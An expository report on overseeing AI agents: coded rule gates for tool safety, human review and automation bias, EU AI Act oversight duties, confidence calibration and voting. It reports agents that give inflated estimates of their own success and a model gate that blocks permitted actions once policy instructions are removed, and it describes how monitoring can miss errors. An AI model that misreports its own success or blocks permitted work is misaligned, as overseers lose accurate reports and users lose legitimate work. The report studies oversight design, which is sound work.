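Rules can also limit what a model has to produce. Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes a prototype that turns the log of an industrial shift into a structured summary for the next crew. At first, a model wrote the whole summary from a single prompt. Every output was valid JSON, a standard data format, but none contained all the required sections with their contents.

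The developers checked every field in the summary and found that the log already contained the values for more than half of them, including times, severity levels and descriptions. In the new design, ordinary code copies those values, and the model only makes judgements, such as how to classify an event or whether a problem was still active at the end of the shift. The model attaches each answer to the identifier of a log entry, and code then combines the answers with the copied values. If the model returns a severity level that differs from the one in the log, the system keeps the original and records the discrepancy.

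In a test on only 15 synthetic logs, the number of complete summaries rose to 7 (47%) with the new design, then to 11 (73%) and 15 (100%) after further fixes.

The model only partly caused the remaining failures, all of which came from logs in which the operator had recorded no system conditions. The code could mark a section as having nothing to report only if the log contained at least one such record, so these logs produced empty sections. The developers had not planned for this case, and repeating the same check would never have revealed the problem. They now record what the system examined and that it found nothing.

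The test checks that required sections exist and that copied values match the log, but not whether the model classified the events correctly, so a complete summary can still be wrong. The test does show that code removes one source of inconsistency. The model no longer writes the severity level, so it can't change it between runs.

### Rules and a model with the same evidence

Rules often seem more reliable than a model because they receive cleaner information. In *ToolGuardian*, Ravindran and Deochake (2026) removed this advantage by giving the rules and the model the same structured facts. The task was to decide whether an AI agent could safely use each of 16 software tools. Eight were harmless, and eight were altered copies that stole data or made unauthorised changes.

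The study compared formal logic rules, a program that adds up risk scores, and gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model run at temperature zero. Each row of the table adds one type of evidence to those used in the row above.

| Evidence | Logic rules | Risk scores | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool's description | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| + system calls | 81% | 81% | 63% |
| + effects in a trial run | 88% | 88% | 88% |
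| + source code | 81% | 69% | 81% |

The equal scores in the first row come from different errors. From the description alone, the logic rules rejected five of the malicious tools and five of the harmless ones, while the model rejected none of either. With evidence from a trial run, each of the three methods made two errors, so the quality of the evidence mattered more than the choice of method.

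More evidence did not always help. The source code showed that some harmless tools could run commands or capture the screen, as administrative software often needs to. The logic rules and the model then rejected two harmless tools, and the risk scores rejected five. A rule that treats a capability as suspicious can fail in the same way under domain shift, for example when an organisation starts to use more powerful but legitimate tools.

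All three methods also decided all 20 runtime scenarios correctly. Ravindran and Deochake designed the scenarios together with the rules, so they caution that this result shows only that the rules work as intended. The ablations are more informative. Without its explicit policy instructions, the model got 15 right, blocking four permitted actions and allowing one that was forbidden. Without rules about combinations of actions, the risk-score program got 16 right and allowed four forbidden workflows. With further rules removed, it got 12 right.

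The missing rules on combinations of actions matter because two actions that are each permitted can be harmful together. An agent may be allowed to read customer records and to update an outside project page, but copying the records to the page would leak them. A gate that checks one action at a time would allow both steps.

A model can also review what rules have decided. *AskALCF* (Jiang, Keceli and colleagues, 2026) describes a help service for supercomputer users at Argonne National Laboratory. One part sorts poor answers by cause, such as missing documentation or a failed search, so that the right team can fix them. An ordered list of 28 rules makes the first decision, and a model that can search the documentation reviews it. The model may overturn a decision only if that decision rests on evidence the model can test itself. After the team revised the rules and the model's instructions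 using experts' corrections, the system agreed with a panel of three experts on 123 of 150 real cases, up from 108. These totals do not show how much of the gain came from the rules and how much from the model.

### Risk tiers for repairing data pipelines

Some decisions differ more in the harm they can do than in how hard they are. For failures in data pipelines, the programs that move and transform records, Eshun, Murage and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Self-Healing for Data & AI Pipelines*, propose a list of permitted repairs with a risk tier for each:

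| Repair | Risk | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|
| Run a failed task again | Low | Automatic, up to five times a day per pipeline |
| Reload a missing section of data | Medium | One person, if confidence in the diagnosis is at least 0.8 |
| Return to an earlier software version | Medium | A person reviews the change |
| Change the structure of a table | High | The agent only recommends it, and a person carries it out |

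Coded rules handle known failures directly, and models diagnose only the rest. If the same diagnosis and repair succeed repeatedly, the team can turn them into a new rule. Models would then handle only new kinds of failure, where their past accuracy is least useful for predicting how well they will do.

No measurements support the proposal, and its tiers depend on assumptions about each pipeline. Rerunning a task is low-risk only if running it twice has the same effect as running it once. One of the generated programs Kothari tested counted a sale twice when the record appeared twice in the same batch. A retry that delivers duplicates to such a program could corrupt a revenue figure without anyone's approval. The tier should therefore depend on the task as well as the type of repair. The confidence threshold of 0.8 also offers protection only if diagnoses with that confidence are usually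 right.

### When rules help under domain shift

A rule stays reliable when it tests a recorded fact whose meaning doesn't change. When a customer rewords a request, the fare class in the airline's database stays the same, so a rule that reads the database returns the same result each time. If the rule relies on the model to extract the fare class from the conversation, the model's mistakes can make the result wrong.

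New kinds of records often match no rule, so the default or the fallback decides more cases even though every rule still works as written. In the parcel audit, the share of cases reaching the default or fallback rose from 13.3% in the training set to 19.7% in the drifted set. An organisation can track this share daily without labels and have people check a sample if it rises suddenly. Tracking the share would not reveal a rule that still fires after a field has changed its meaning, as the rule about shared liability could have done.

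Coded rules are at a disadvantage just after a policy changes. Suppose the company in the earlier example drops the word "marketing" from its sign-off rule for data exports. A gate that checks for a marketing purpose will keep letting other exports through without sign-off until someone edits it. A model that receives the new text may apply it at once, though the moderation experiments showed that it may not do so in every case. Once someone corrects the gate, it applies the new condition to every request whose facts it reads correctly.

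Hard gates therefore suit prohibitions that can be checked against recorded facts, especially where one wrong approval does lasting harm. They are a poor substitute for judgement about evidence, intent or exceptions, and the parcel rules missed most unjustified appeals in cases that needed such judgement. Each gate also needs an owner who reviews a sample of what it blocked and what it let through, because a gate that has become wrong will repeat the error every time.

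## Studies of human reviewers

Coded gates stop only the errors that someone foresaw, so many organisations also have people check an agent's decisions. Under full review, a person approves every decision before it takes effect. Under random review, people check a random sample of decisions, which measures how often the agent is wrong but corrects few of its errors. Under selective review, the system escalates some cases, usually those with low confidence or high stakes, and decides the rest without a person. All three depend on reviewers noticing the agent's mistakes, and reviewers in experiments often miss them.

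### How common review is

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed 306 people who build agents and analysed the 86 replies about agents in use or on trial. Of the 31 who answered a question about evaluation, 74% said that people check the outputs, 52% use a language model as a judge and 42% use coded rules. The abstract says that 74% "depend primarily on human evaluation", but respondents could choose several methods, so the answers show only that they use it. The 95% Wilson interval for the 74% figure is 57% to 86%, which does not account for the many respondents who came from the researchers' own networks.

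Of the 60 respondents to a separate question, 68% said their agent takes at most about ten steps before a person intervenes. Pan and colleagues also interviewed 20 teams. At one company, engineers approve each repair the agent recommends before carrying it out. Two other teams have a language model score the confidence of each answer, then send the low-scoring answers to experts and check a random share of the rest. The survey counts teams rather than decisions, so it doesn't measure what share of decisions a person sees or how many errors reviewers catch.

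### One reviewer, three reviewers or three models

The image-sharing platform Pinterest estimates every day what share of its views go to posts that break its policies. A language model labels a sample of posts, and Pinterest uses the labels only for measurement, not to remove posts. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) compares models and people on posts that policy experts had labelled. The baseline is a single review by a trained reviewer who is not a policy expert. The table shows differences from that baseline, in percentage points, for two policy areas, A and B. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless posts wrongly flagged, so a negative difference is better.

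| Labeller | F1, A | Recall, A | False-positive rate, A | F1, B | Recall, B | False-positive rate, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three reviewers | +3.4 | +3.3 | −1.9 | +2.7 | +2.8 | −1.3 |
| Majority of three model votes | −1.8 | −5.0 | −2.7 | −0.6 | −0.4 | +0.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.2 | +4.0 | +3.3 | +2.4 | +8.2 | +3.7 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | −3.8 | −8.0 | −2.7 | −4.5 | −7.5 | −0.6 |
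| Claude Opus 4.6 | −8.8 | −14.0 | −2.7 | −4.1 | −4.1 | +2.1 |

Three reviewers did better than one in both areas. If each reviewer is right with probability *p* and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³, which is 97.2% when *p* is 90%. Real reviewers gain less when they misread the same ambiguous rule. Pinterest keeps its absolute scores confidential, so outsiders can't tell how close the actual gain came to the one this formula predicts.

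The panel of three models came within 1.8 and 0.6 points of a single reviewer on F1 in the two areas. Gemini 3.1 Pro alone had a higher F1 than both the reviewer and the panel in both areas, which contradicts Dobi and colleagues' statement that even the best single models trail the reviewer. They give no margins of error, however, so Gemini's 0.2-point lead over the reviewer in area A means little.

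F1 is also a poor guide when violations are rare. In area A, Gemini wrongly flagged 33 more of every 1,000 harmless posts than the reviewer did. If one post in 1,000 breaks the policy, Gemini's better recall would find one extra violation in 25,000 posts but add about 820 false flags. The real number of extra false flags would probably be lower, because expert-labeled sets tend to contain more borderline posts than daily traffic does. But for rare violations in area A, the panel's lower false-positive rate may well matter more than Gemini's higher F1. Pinterest says a model's label costs less than a tenth as much as a human's, so three votes would still cost less than a third of one human review.

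People remain part of the system because Pinterest sends them a random share of each day's sample. Their labels show how far the model's errors distort the estimate. If the true share of violations is *θ*, the model's recall is *r* and its false-positive rate is *f*, the share it reports is

$$m = r\theta + f(1-\theta), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta = \frac{m-f}{r-f}$$

Suppose that 0.1% of views are of violating content, and the model flags 90% of these but also 0.1% of harmless content. Its flags would then give a rate of 0.19%, nearly double the true rate, and the second formula would correct this to 0.1%. Reviewers have to label many harmless posts to estimate *f* well, because the model would wrongly flag only one in 1,000. An organisation could apply the same correction to an agent's count of duplicate records, but not if it reviewed only doubtful cases, because their error rates differ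 from those in the whole file.

### How reviewers respond to wrong advice

Pinterest's reviewers worked without a machine's recommendation. A person who approves an agent's decisions sees its answer, which can lead to automation bias.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, studied human reviewers on a data-quality task. They asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that were presented as copied from company reports by an AI. The researchers had supplied the figures themselves and included errors like those language models had made in earlier work. Each person checked ten figures. Only the last seven counted towards the results, and four of those were wrong.

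Reviewers caught 82% of wrong digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or emissions category. They caught only 31% of errors that broke one of the task's rules, such as the rule that a figure must cover the whole company. Ordinary code can find wrong digits by comparing a figure with the source table, so organisations least need reviewers for the errors that reviewers caught most often. Reviewers also rejected good data. Only 21% recognised that one figure was correct, which required knowing two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity.

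Everyone in the experiment saw a suggestion, so some of these errors may have occurred because the rules were difficult to apply, not because participants deferred to the machine. Participants with a favourable view of AI missed more wrong figures than sceptics did, while sceptics rejected more correct ones. This suggests some deference, although the two groups may also differ in other ways.

Shaw and Nave's *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial* compares how people reason with and without an AI assistant. Across three experiments, 1,372 people solved puzzles that invite a quick but wrong answer. Some could consult an assistant that the researchers had secretly set to answer correctly or incorrectly. In the first experiment, access to the assistant raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 15 points when it was wrong. Futurism's *Just Giving Up* reports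 that the 359 participants followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time. Access also made people more confident, even though the assistant was wrong about half the time, according to Wharton Executive Education (2026). A team therefore can't rely on reviewers to know which of their approvals to recheck.

Other experiments found much less automation bias. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 9.0% of a public sample of 1,592 followed wrong advice, as did 3.9% of cadets at West Point, the US military academy. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. Part of the gap from Shaw and Nave's 79.8% arises because their figure covers only cases where the advice was wrong, whereas the 9.0% is 143 people out of the whole sample, which seems to include people who received correct advice. Motivation probably matters too, since online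 workers lose little by approving a wrong answer to a puzzle.

Evidence on professionals is mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't, and the four that didn't all tested experts on tasks from their own field. But *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which wrong suggestions misled even the most experienced radiologists. The 27 participants rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced and from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Reviewers have the same reason to trust an agent that has worked well for months,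 and a shift in the data could then cause errors after they have stopped looking for them.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in ordinary clinical work that looked for signs that doctors copy a chatbot's assessments. A classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but the comparison does not measure how often doctors catch a wrong assessment.

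### What reduces automation bias

One remedy, called cognitive forcing, is to have reviewers decide before they see the machine's answer. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises earlier research in which forcing reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did, at least for single decisions. It also cites an experiment with 373 people on the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forms of forcing all failed.

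Deciding before seeing an AI's advice doesn't help if people then abandon a correct answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. In 67 of 560 assessments, the advice moved their estimate across a 25% threshold. These changes corrected 29 errors and introduced 38, so by this measure the experts would have done slightly better without the advice. The paper reports automation bias of about 7%, or 38 in 560. Wrong advice can overturn only a correct first judgement, so the rate among cases where this could happen must be higher. Time pressure did not make such reversals more common, but it seems to have made the resulting estimates worse.

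In an access-control system, reviewers could record their own judgement before seeing the agent's answer. The system could then compare the two and send every disagreement to a second person, so that nobody revises a decision alone. This takes more work than approving the agent's answer, because the reviewer has to decide every case from scratch.

In five studies with 731 people that *AI Watchdog* cites, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task. An explanation that names the policy clause and quotes the relevant line of the request could meet that condition, but a page of reasoning would not. Reviewers could also be shown arguments for both possible answers. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), participants who saw such arguments from a language model were more accurate in cases where the model's own guess was wrong. This result comes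 from an exploratory analysis with GPT-3.5, an old model, so it needs to be replicated.

Payment alone has done little to improve accuracy. Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants a bonus for ranking in the top 10%, and accuracy did not change. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, with 450 people, half received 20 cents per correct answer and were told immediately whether they were right. This group rejected 42% of the wrong advice, compared with 20% in the other half, as PsyPost's *high trust in ai leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender study finds* reports. The experiment combined payment with feedback, so it can't separate their effects. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes another test in which access to a model that was usually wrong cut accuracy from 27% to 9%. Payment raised it only to 16%. These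 results suggest that feedback accounted for much of the improvement in Shaw and Nave's experiment. An organisation can give feedback only on cases whose answers it knows, but it could mix settled old cases into its reviewers' daily work.

The effort of disagreeing also matters. Beck and colleagues required half of their participants to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected one. This group rejected fewer figures, both wrong and right, and overall accuracy was about the same (68% with the requirement and 66% without). If missed errors do more harm than false alarms, it is better to let reviewers reject a figure without correcting it and have someone else make the correction.

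### Labels from reviewers who saw the machine's answer

Organisations often reuse reviewers' decisions as the correct answers when they measure the agent's accuracy. If reviewers are biased towards the agent's answer, the measured accuracy will be too high.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested how seeing a model's suggested labels affects the labels people choose, in an experiment with 410 people. Groups of five assigned themes to 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health and vaccination, and a theme counted as correct if at least three of the five chose it. GPT-4's labels had an F1 of 0.47 when scored against the choices of people who had worked without help, and 0.79 when scored against those of people who had seen GPT-4's labels as suggestions. For Llama 3.1 70B, the score rose from 0.44 to 0.79.

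The suggestions also changed what a reader might conclude about the city from the data. With GPT-4's suggestions, people found 19 excerpts in which a speaker based a decision about vaccination on data, compared with four without them. Some of the additional excerpts may be real cases that unaided readers overlooked, since the themes are open to interpretation and people agreed only moderately on them. People also took longer with suggestions, at 66 to 91 seconds per excerpt instead of 54, although part of the increase came from an extra question about whether the suggestions had helped.

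Where a case has one right answer, the size of the inflation is easy to calculate. If the agent is right in a share *a* of cases, and reviewers accept every right answer and a share *w* of the wrong ones, its measured accuracy is

$$a + (1-a)w$$

An agent that is right 80% of the time would score 88% if reviewers accepted 40% of its errors. It would score 94% if they accepted 69%, the share of rule-breaking errors that participants accepted in Beck and colleagues' study. Accepted errors also enter the answer key, so a better agent that avoided them would lose points.

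In the benchmark *DOCKET* (2026), which concerns public comments on proposed US regulations, an annotator saw each of the model's labels and upheld 97 of 102. The researchers note that this is not a blind test. In the benchmark *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), a reviewer who had not seen the existing labels judged whether 100 episodes of agent behaviour complied with a policy, and agreed with 98 of the labels. The tasks are too different to compare the percentages, but only the blind check rules out the reviewer being influenced by the label. The auditors' labels in the parcel study have the same weakness as *DOCKET*'s check.

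An organisation can measure the agent's accuracy using only a random sample of cases that people decide without seeing the agent's answer. Reviewers of other cases can still see the answer.

### How many errors a review team can remove

Suppose that an agent makes 10,000 decisions, of which 500 are wrong. The team has time to review 1,000, and reviewers catch 80% of the errors they see. If *E* is the number of errors, *s* the share of them that reaches a reviewer and *c* the share of those that the reviewer catches, the number left is

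$$E(1 - sc)$$

A random tenth of the decisions contains about a tenth of the errors. A selection rule, such as one based on the model's confidence, can find a much larger share, but that share may fall when the data change. The table shows a hypothetical case in which the rule finds 60% of the errors at first. A shift in the data then doubles the number of errors and reduces the share the rule finds to 30%.

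| Decisions reviewed | Errors made | Errors reviewers see | Errors corrected | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 at random | 500 | 50 | 40 | 460 |
| 1,000 selected | 500 | 300 | 240 | 260 |
| 1,000 at random, after the shift | 1,000 | 100 | 80 | 920 |
| 1,000 selected, after the shift | 1,000 | 300 | 240 | 760 |
| All 10,000 | 500 | 500 | 400 | 100 |

Selection still works better than random review after the shift, but the number of errors left has nearly tripled, from 260 to 760. The reviewers would have no way of noticing, because they still see 300 errors in 1,000 cases and correct 240 of them. All the additional errors are among the 9,000 decisions that nobody reviews.

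A small random check of those 9,000 would reveal the change, because 200 of them are wrong before the shift and 700 after it. In a random sample of 200, reviewers who catch 80% of errors would find about four before the shift and about 12 after it. If the team has no time for extra cases, it can review this sample in place of 200 of the selected cases. When there is no shift, this leaves at most about 45 more errors, as long as the dropped cases are no more error-prone than the rest of the selection.

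Full review leaves the fewest errors in the table, but it takes many hours. Beck and colleagues' participants took about 48 seconds per figure once they had settled in. At that pace, 1,000 cases take 13 hours and 10,000 take 133. Reviewers also overturn some correct decisions. If they did so 2% of the time, full review would add 190 errors and leave 290 in total, while selective review would add 14 and leave 274.

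The catch rate matters as much as the number of cases reviewed. If reviewers catch only 31% of errors, as with the broken rules in the emissions task, full review leaves 345 errors, more than selective review leaves at an 80% catch rate. A team with a low catch rate may therefore gain more from clearer rules or fewer cases per reviewer than from checking more decisions.

### What the EU AI Act requires

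Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including those that assess a person's creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits. The requirement would not normally apply to an agent that removes duplicate products from a catalogue.

Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand its abilities and limits, monitor it for faults, interpret its output, disregard or reverse a decision, and stop the system. The article also names automation bias as something they must be able to remain aware of. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, at least two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires organisations using a high-risk system to assign its oversight to people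 with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force in July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems, the National Law Review reported that month. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products EU safety law already regulates.

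Article 14 requires oversight in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context. It doesn't require a person to review every decision or set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. Warning reviewers about automation bias would address one of its requirements, but the experiments give little evidence that awareness alone makes people catch more errors. An organisation can test how well its reviewers catch errors by planting decisions it knows to be wrong among the real ones, in places where they can do no harm, and counting how many the reviewers reverse.

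## Measuring output uncertainty and latency

Selective review works only if an agent's confidence is lower for wrong decisions than for right ones. Otherwise, reviewers are checking little more than a random sample. Measuring uncertainty more accurately usually takes extra runs or checks, which delay the decision.

### Where a confidence score comes from

A team can get a confidence score by asking the model for one (stated confidence), reading the probability the model assigned to a token such as "approve", or running the agent several times and counting how many runs agree.

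These scores can differ for the same decision. A model that reasons at length before its verdict has usually settled on an answer by the time it writes "approve", so that token may have a probability near 100% even though another run would have reasoned its way to "deny". *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and poorly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse. Researchers who compared the scores have disagreed about which is best, and according to *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), the ranking can change with the measurement method even when the answers stay the same.

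Two measures recur in these studies. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts decisions into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. If group *b* holds *n_b* of *N* decisions, then

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b \rvert$$

The AUROC measures discrimination, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right decision has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Escalation depends mainly on discrimination, because a team with enough labelled cases can correct scores that are uniformly too high, but that correction doesn't change the order of the cases.

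### Agents that expect to succeed

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 hard programming tasks. A second agent running the same model then reviewed each solution and estimated the chance that it was correct. In another condition, the second agent estimated the chance of success before any attempt, based on the task description and the existing code.

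| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate after the attempt | AUROC after | AUROC before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.55 | 0.64 |

All three models were far too optimistic, and their estimates barely separated good solutions from bad ones. Seeing the solution did not help, perhaps because a plausible-looking solution made the reviewing agent more confident. With only 100 tasks, however, the differences between the last two columns could be due to chance.

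Telling GPT-5.2-Codex to search for bugs lowered its ECE from 0.42 to 0.30. A simple formula fitted to the outcomes lowered it to 0.01, which is almost perfect calibration. But the formula only rescaled the estimates, so the AUROC would still be 0.58. A review queue sorted by these estimates would be little better than a random one.

Kaddour and colleagues also asked the agent for confidence estimates while it was working. Claude's confidence fell during 97% of the tasks, by about as much in successful attempts as in failed ones. A team that escalated every task in which confidence dropped would have escalated nearly all of them.

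Agents usually failed these tasks, which is unlikely to be true of routine policy decisions. Rabanser and colleagues provide evidence closer to policy work. They found that discrimination did not improve as much as calibration, whose improvement was described earlier. Discrimination generally improved on the airline tasks of τ-bench, but on GAIA's open-ended questions it did not improve noticeably and got worse in some of the newest models. Removing the airline tasks with faulty answer keys made the agents look much better calibrated, because a faulty key can mark a confident, correct answer as wrong and make the agent appear overconfident.

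ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested the stated confidence of 15 frontier models and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) recommends using agents' stated confidence to rank cases but not as a probability. The AUROCs in the programming experiment show that even the ranking can be nearly useless, so a team has to measure it on its own cases.

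### Training an agent to predict its own failure

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, to estimate at every step whether its whole attempt would succeed. The model worked in a simulated household, text games and a simulated online shop. If *c* is its stated confidence and *Y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the reward for its estimate is

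$$1 - (c - Y)^2$$

On average, this reward is highest when the model's confidence equals its true chance of success. If the model succeeds 30% of the time, a confidence of 0.3 gives an average reward of 0.79, while a confidence of 0.9 gives only 0.43.

On recorded attempts, training raised the AUROC from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85. When the agent acted live in the simulated household, its ECE fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. But a formula that used only the step number and output length reached an AUROC of 0.79–0.86 and beat the trained confidence in two of the three environments. Much of the gain may therefore arise because long attempts tend to fail. Some of the gain remained after Hathidara removed the effect of length, with AUROCs of 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81.

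The agent became better at recognising which tasks it would fail than at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. That is enough for escalation, where a person takes over the hard cases, but less useful for choosing the best of several runs.

Before training, the model's token probabilities predicted success better than its stated confidence did. After training, the token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.43 in the online shop, which is worse than guessing, while stated confidence reached 0.85. A team that escalates cases based on token probabilities therefore needs to retest them whenever it changes model version.

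### Calibration in and out of domain

Confidence scores can be very well calibrated on familiar data. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Model-Based Entity Matching*, Kamsteeg, Cardenas-Cartagena and colleagues (2025) used a version of RoBERTa, a small language model, to decide whether two records describe the same thing. Its ECE ranged from 0.004 to 0.055 across four datasets, including the Abt-Buy product pairs that Shrestha used.

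New kinds of cases usually make calibration worse. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tests a method that takes the most common answer from several runs and averages the confidence stated in those runs. Its ECE was 0.176 on benchmarks like the training data and 0.305 on others. Extra calibration training cut these figures to 0.097 and 0.182, which left the error on unfamiliar benchmarks about the same as it had been on familiar ones before that training.

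Other methods also became less reliable on unfamiliar data. In *Confidence Before Answering* (2026), separate models trained to judge correctness improved calibration in their own domain, but not consistently on programming and factual questions. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports better results for a method based on agreement between answers. When the language of the questions changed, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for raw token probabilities. But a variant that worked well on familiar data did worse than raw token probabilities when it was moved between mathematics datasets.

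These experiments used academic questions, so the sizes of the changes may not apply to customer records or access requests. They still show one way selective review can miss more errors after a shift. When an agent is overconfident about new records, more of its errors score above a fixed confidence threshold and go unreviewed.

### Contested cases and costly cases

Content moderation adds a complication because people often disagree about the right answer. In *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, Yadav (2026) tested a cheap commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. Each of the 142,658 test comments came with the share of human raters who had called it toxic.

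On randomly drawn comments, the model's ECE was 0.33, which recalibration reduced to 0.13. When the model gave a 97% probability of toxicity, only 49% of raters agreed on average. This ECE compares the model's probability with the share of raters who called a comment toxic, so it partly penalises the model for being sure of the majority verdict. For "Thank you for clearly demonstrating your lack of a functioning brain", the model gave 96%, which fits the majority verdict but overstates the share of raters who called the comment toxic, which was 59%.

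Running the model again would not have revealed the dispute, because its probabilities varied by only about 0.009 between repeats. Its confidence was also no better than chance at identifying the comments that divided raters most (AUROC 0.46). Yadav got an AUROC of 0.75 by asking six narrower questions in the same call, such as whether the comment was a threat or an insult, and measuring how uncertain the answers were. On a separate set of 435 comments, the advantage was much smaller (0.61 against 0.56).

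The model's ordinary confidence was still better for deciding which cases to escalate when the aim was to avoid serious mistakes. A moderation team may therefore need both signals. It can send contested cases to whoever writes the policy, and send a reviewer the cases where a wrong action would do the most harm. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and Ben-Porat, 2026) trains a separate model to predict moderation errors from token probabilities and from indicators of whether the content is ambiguous or the policy leaves something out.

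### Three agents and 1,499 questions

In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used disagreement between agents to decide which cases needed another opinion. The agents had to settle 1,499 questions about events in late 2025, such as whether the FDA had approved a certain eye treatment by 31 December. Written criteria specified what counted as a yes and which sources the agents could use, so the task resembled applying a policy.

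Three agents running on Gemini 3 Pro researched each question on the web. Two had the same prompt and the third had a different one. They disagreed on 131 questions, or 8.7%, and a fourth agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 then acted as tiebreaker. Where two of the three had agreed, Opus chose their answer 74% of the time.

An expert checked 100 randomly chosen questions by hand and found four errors. The estimated error rate is 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. In two cases, the system gave the wrong yes-or-no answer. In the other two, it should have annulled the question because the permitted sources did not contain the necessary data.

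The vote was poorly suited to catching the missing annulments. The Gemini agents alone would not have annulled any questions, because they tended to trust search results without checking whether the criteria allowed the source. When all three gave the same answer to a question that should have been annulled, it did not go to Opus. The system annulled five questions in the whole set, whereas the expert annulled three of the 100 questions, which suggests a total of about 45, with an interval of 16 to 126.

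One question was whether a US department had listed any road-safety grants on its website between 15 October and 31 December. Gemini answered from the current page because its "last updated" date fell in that period. Depending on the prompt, Opus either recognised that the current page was not enough to answer the question or found archived copies from the right dates. A data-quality agent could make Gemini's mistake with a customer record by treating a recent timestamp as proof that the address is current.

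The two agents with identical prompts disagreed on 70 questions, and each disagreed with the third agent, which had a different prompt, on 100 to 102. Changing the prompt therefore revealed more doubtful answers than repeating it did, though the study does not show how many of them were errors.

Checking a question by hand took 13 minutes on average. At that rate, a person would need about 28 hours to check the 131 disputed questions and 325 hours to check all 1,499. Checking only the disputed questions avoids most of that work, but only checking a random sample of the unanimous answers can show how many of those are wrong.

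### What a vote can gain

If each of three runs is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 3 × 0.8² − 2 × 0.8³ = 89.6% of the time, by the earlier formula for three reviewers. As with Shrestha's product labels, voting does not improve accuracy when the agent repeats the same error. The table shows three invented agents that make yes-or-no decisions, each 80% accurate on a single run.

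| Where the errors fall | Majority of three right | Runs disagree | All three wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every case has an 80% chance of success | 89.6% | 48% | 0.8% |
| 80% of cases always right, 20% always wrong | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| 80% of cases right in 95% of runs, 20% right in 20% of runs | 81.5% | 21% | 10% |

With the third agent, the vote improves the easy cases but makes the hard ones worse, because the wrong answer usually wins there. More runs would not help. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) explains that the accuracy of such a vote approaches the share of cases in which the right answer is the model's most common one, which here is 80%. It also gives a formula for how much correlated votes are worth. If the correlation between any two of *N* votes is *ρ*, they carry as much information as

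$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

independent votes. At a correlation of 0.5, three votes are worth 1.5 and ten are worth 1.8.

Using different models does not guarantee independent errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The vote may also have done worse partly because it gave weak and strong models equal weight.

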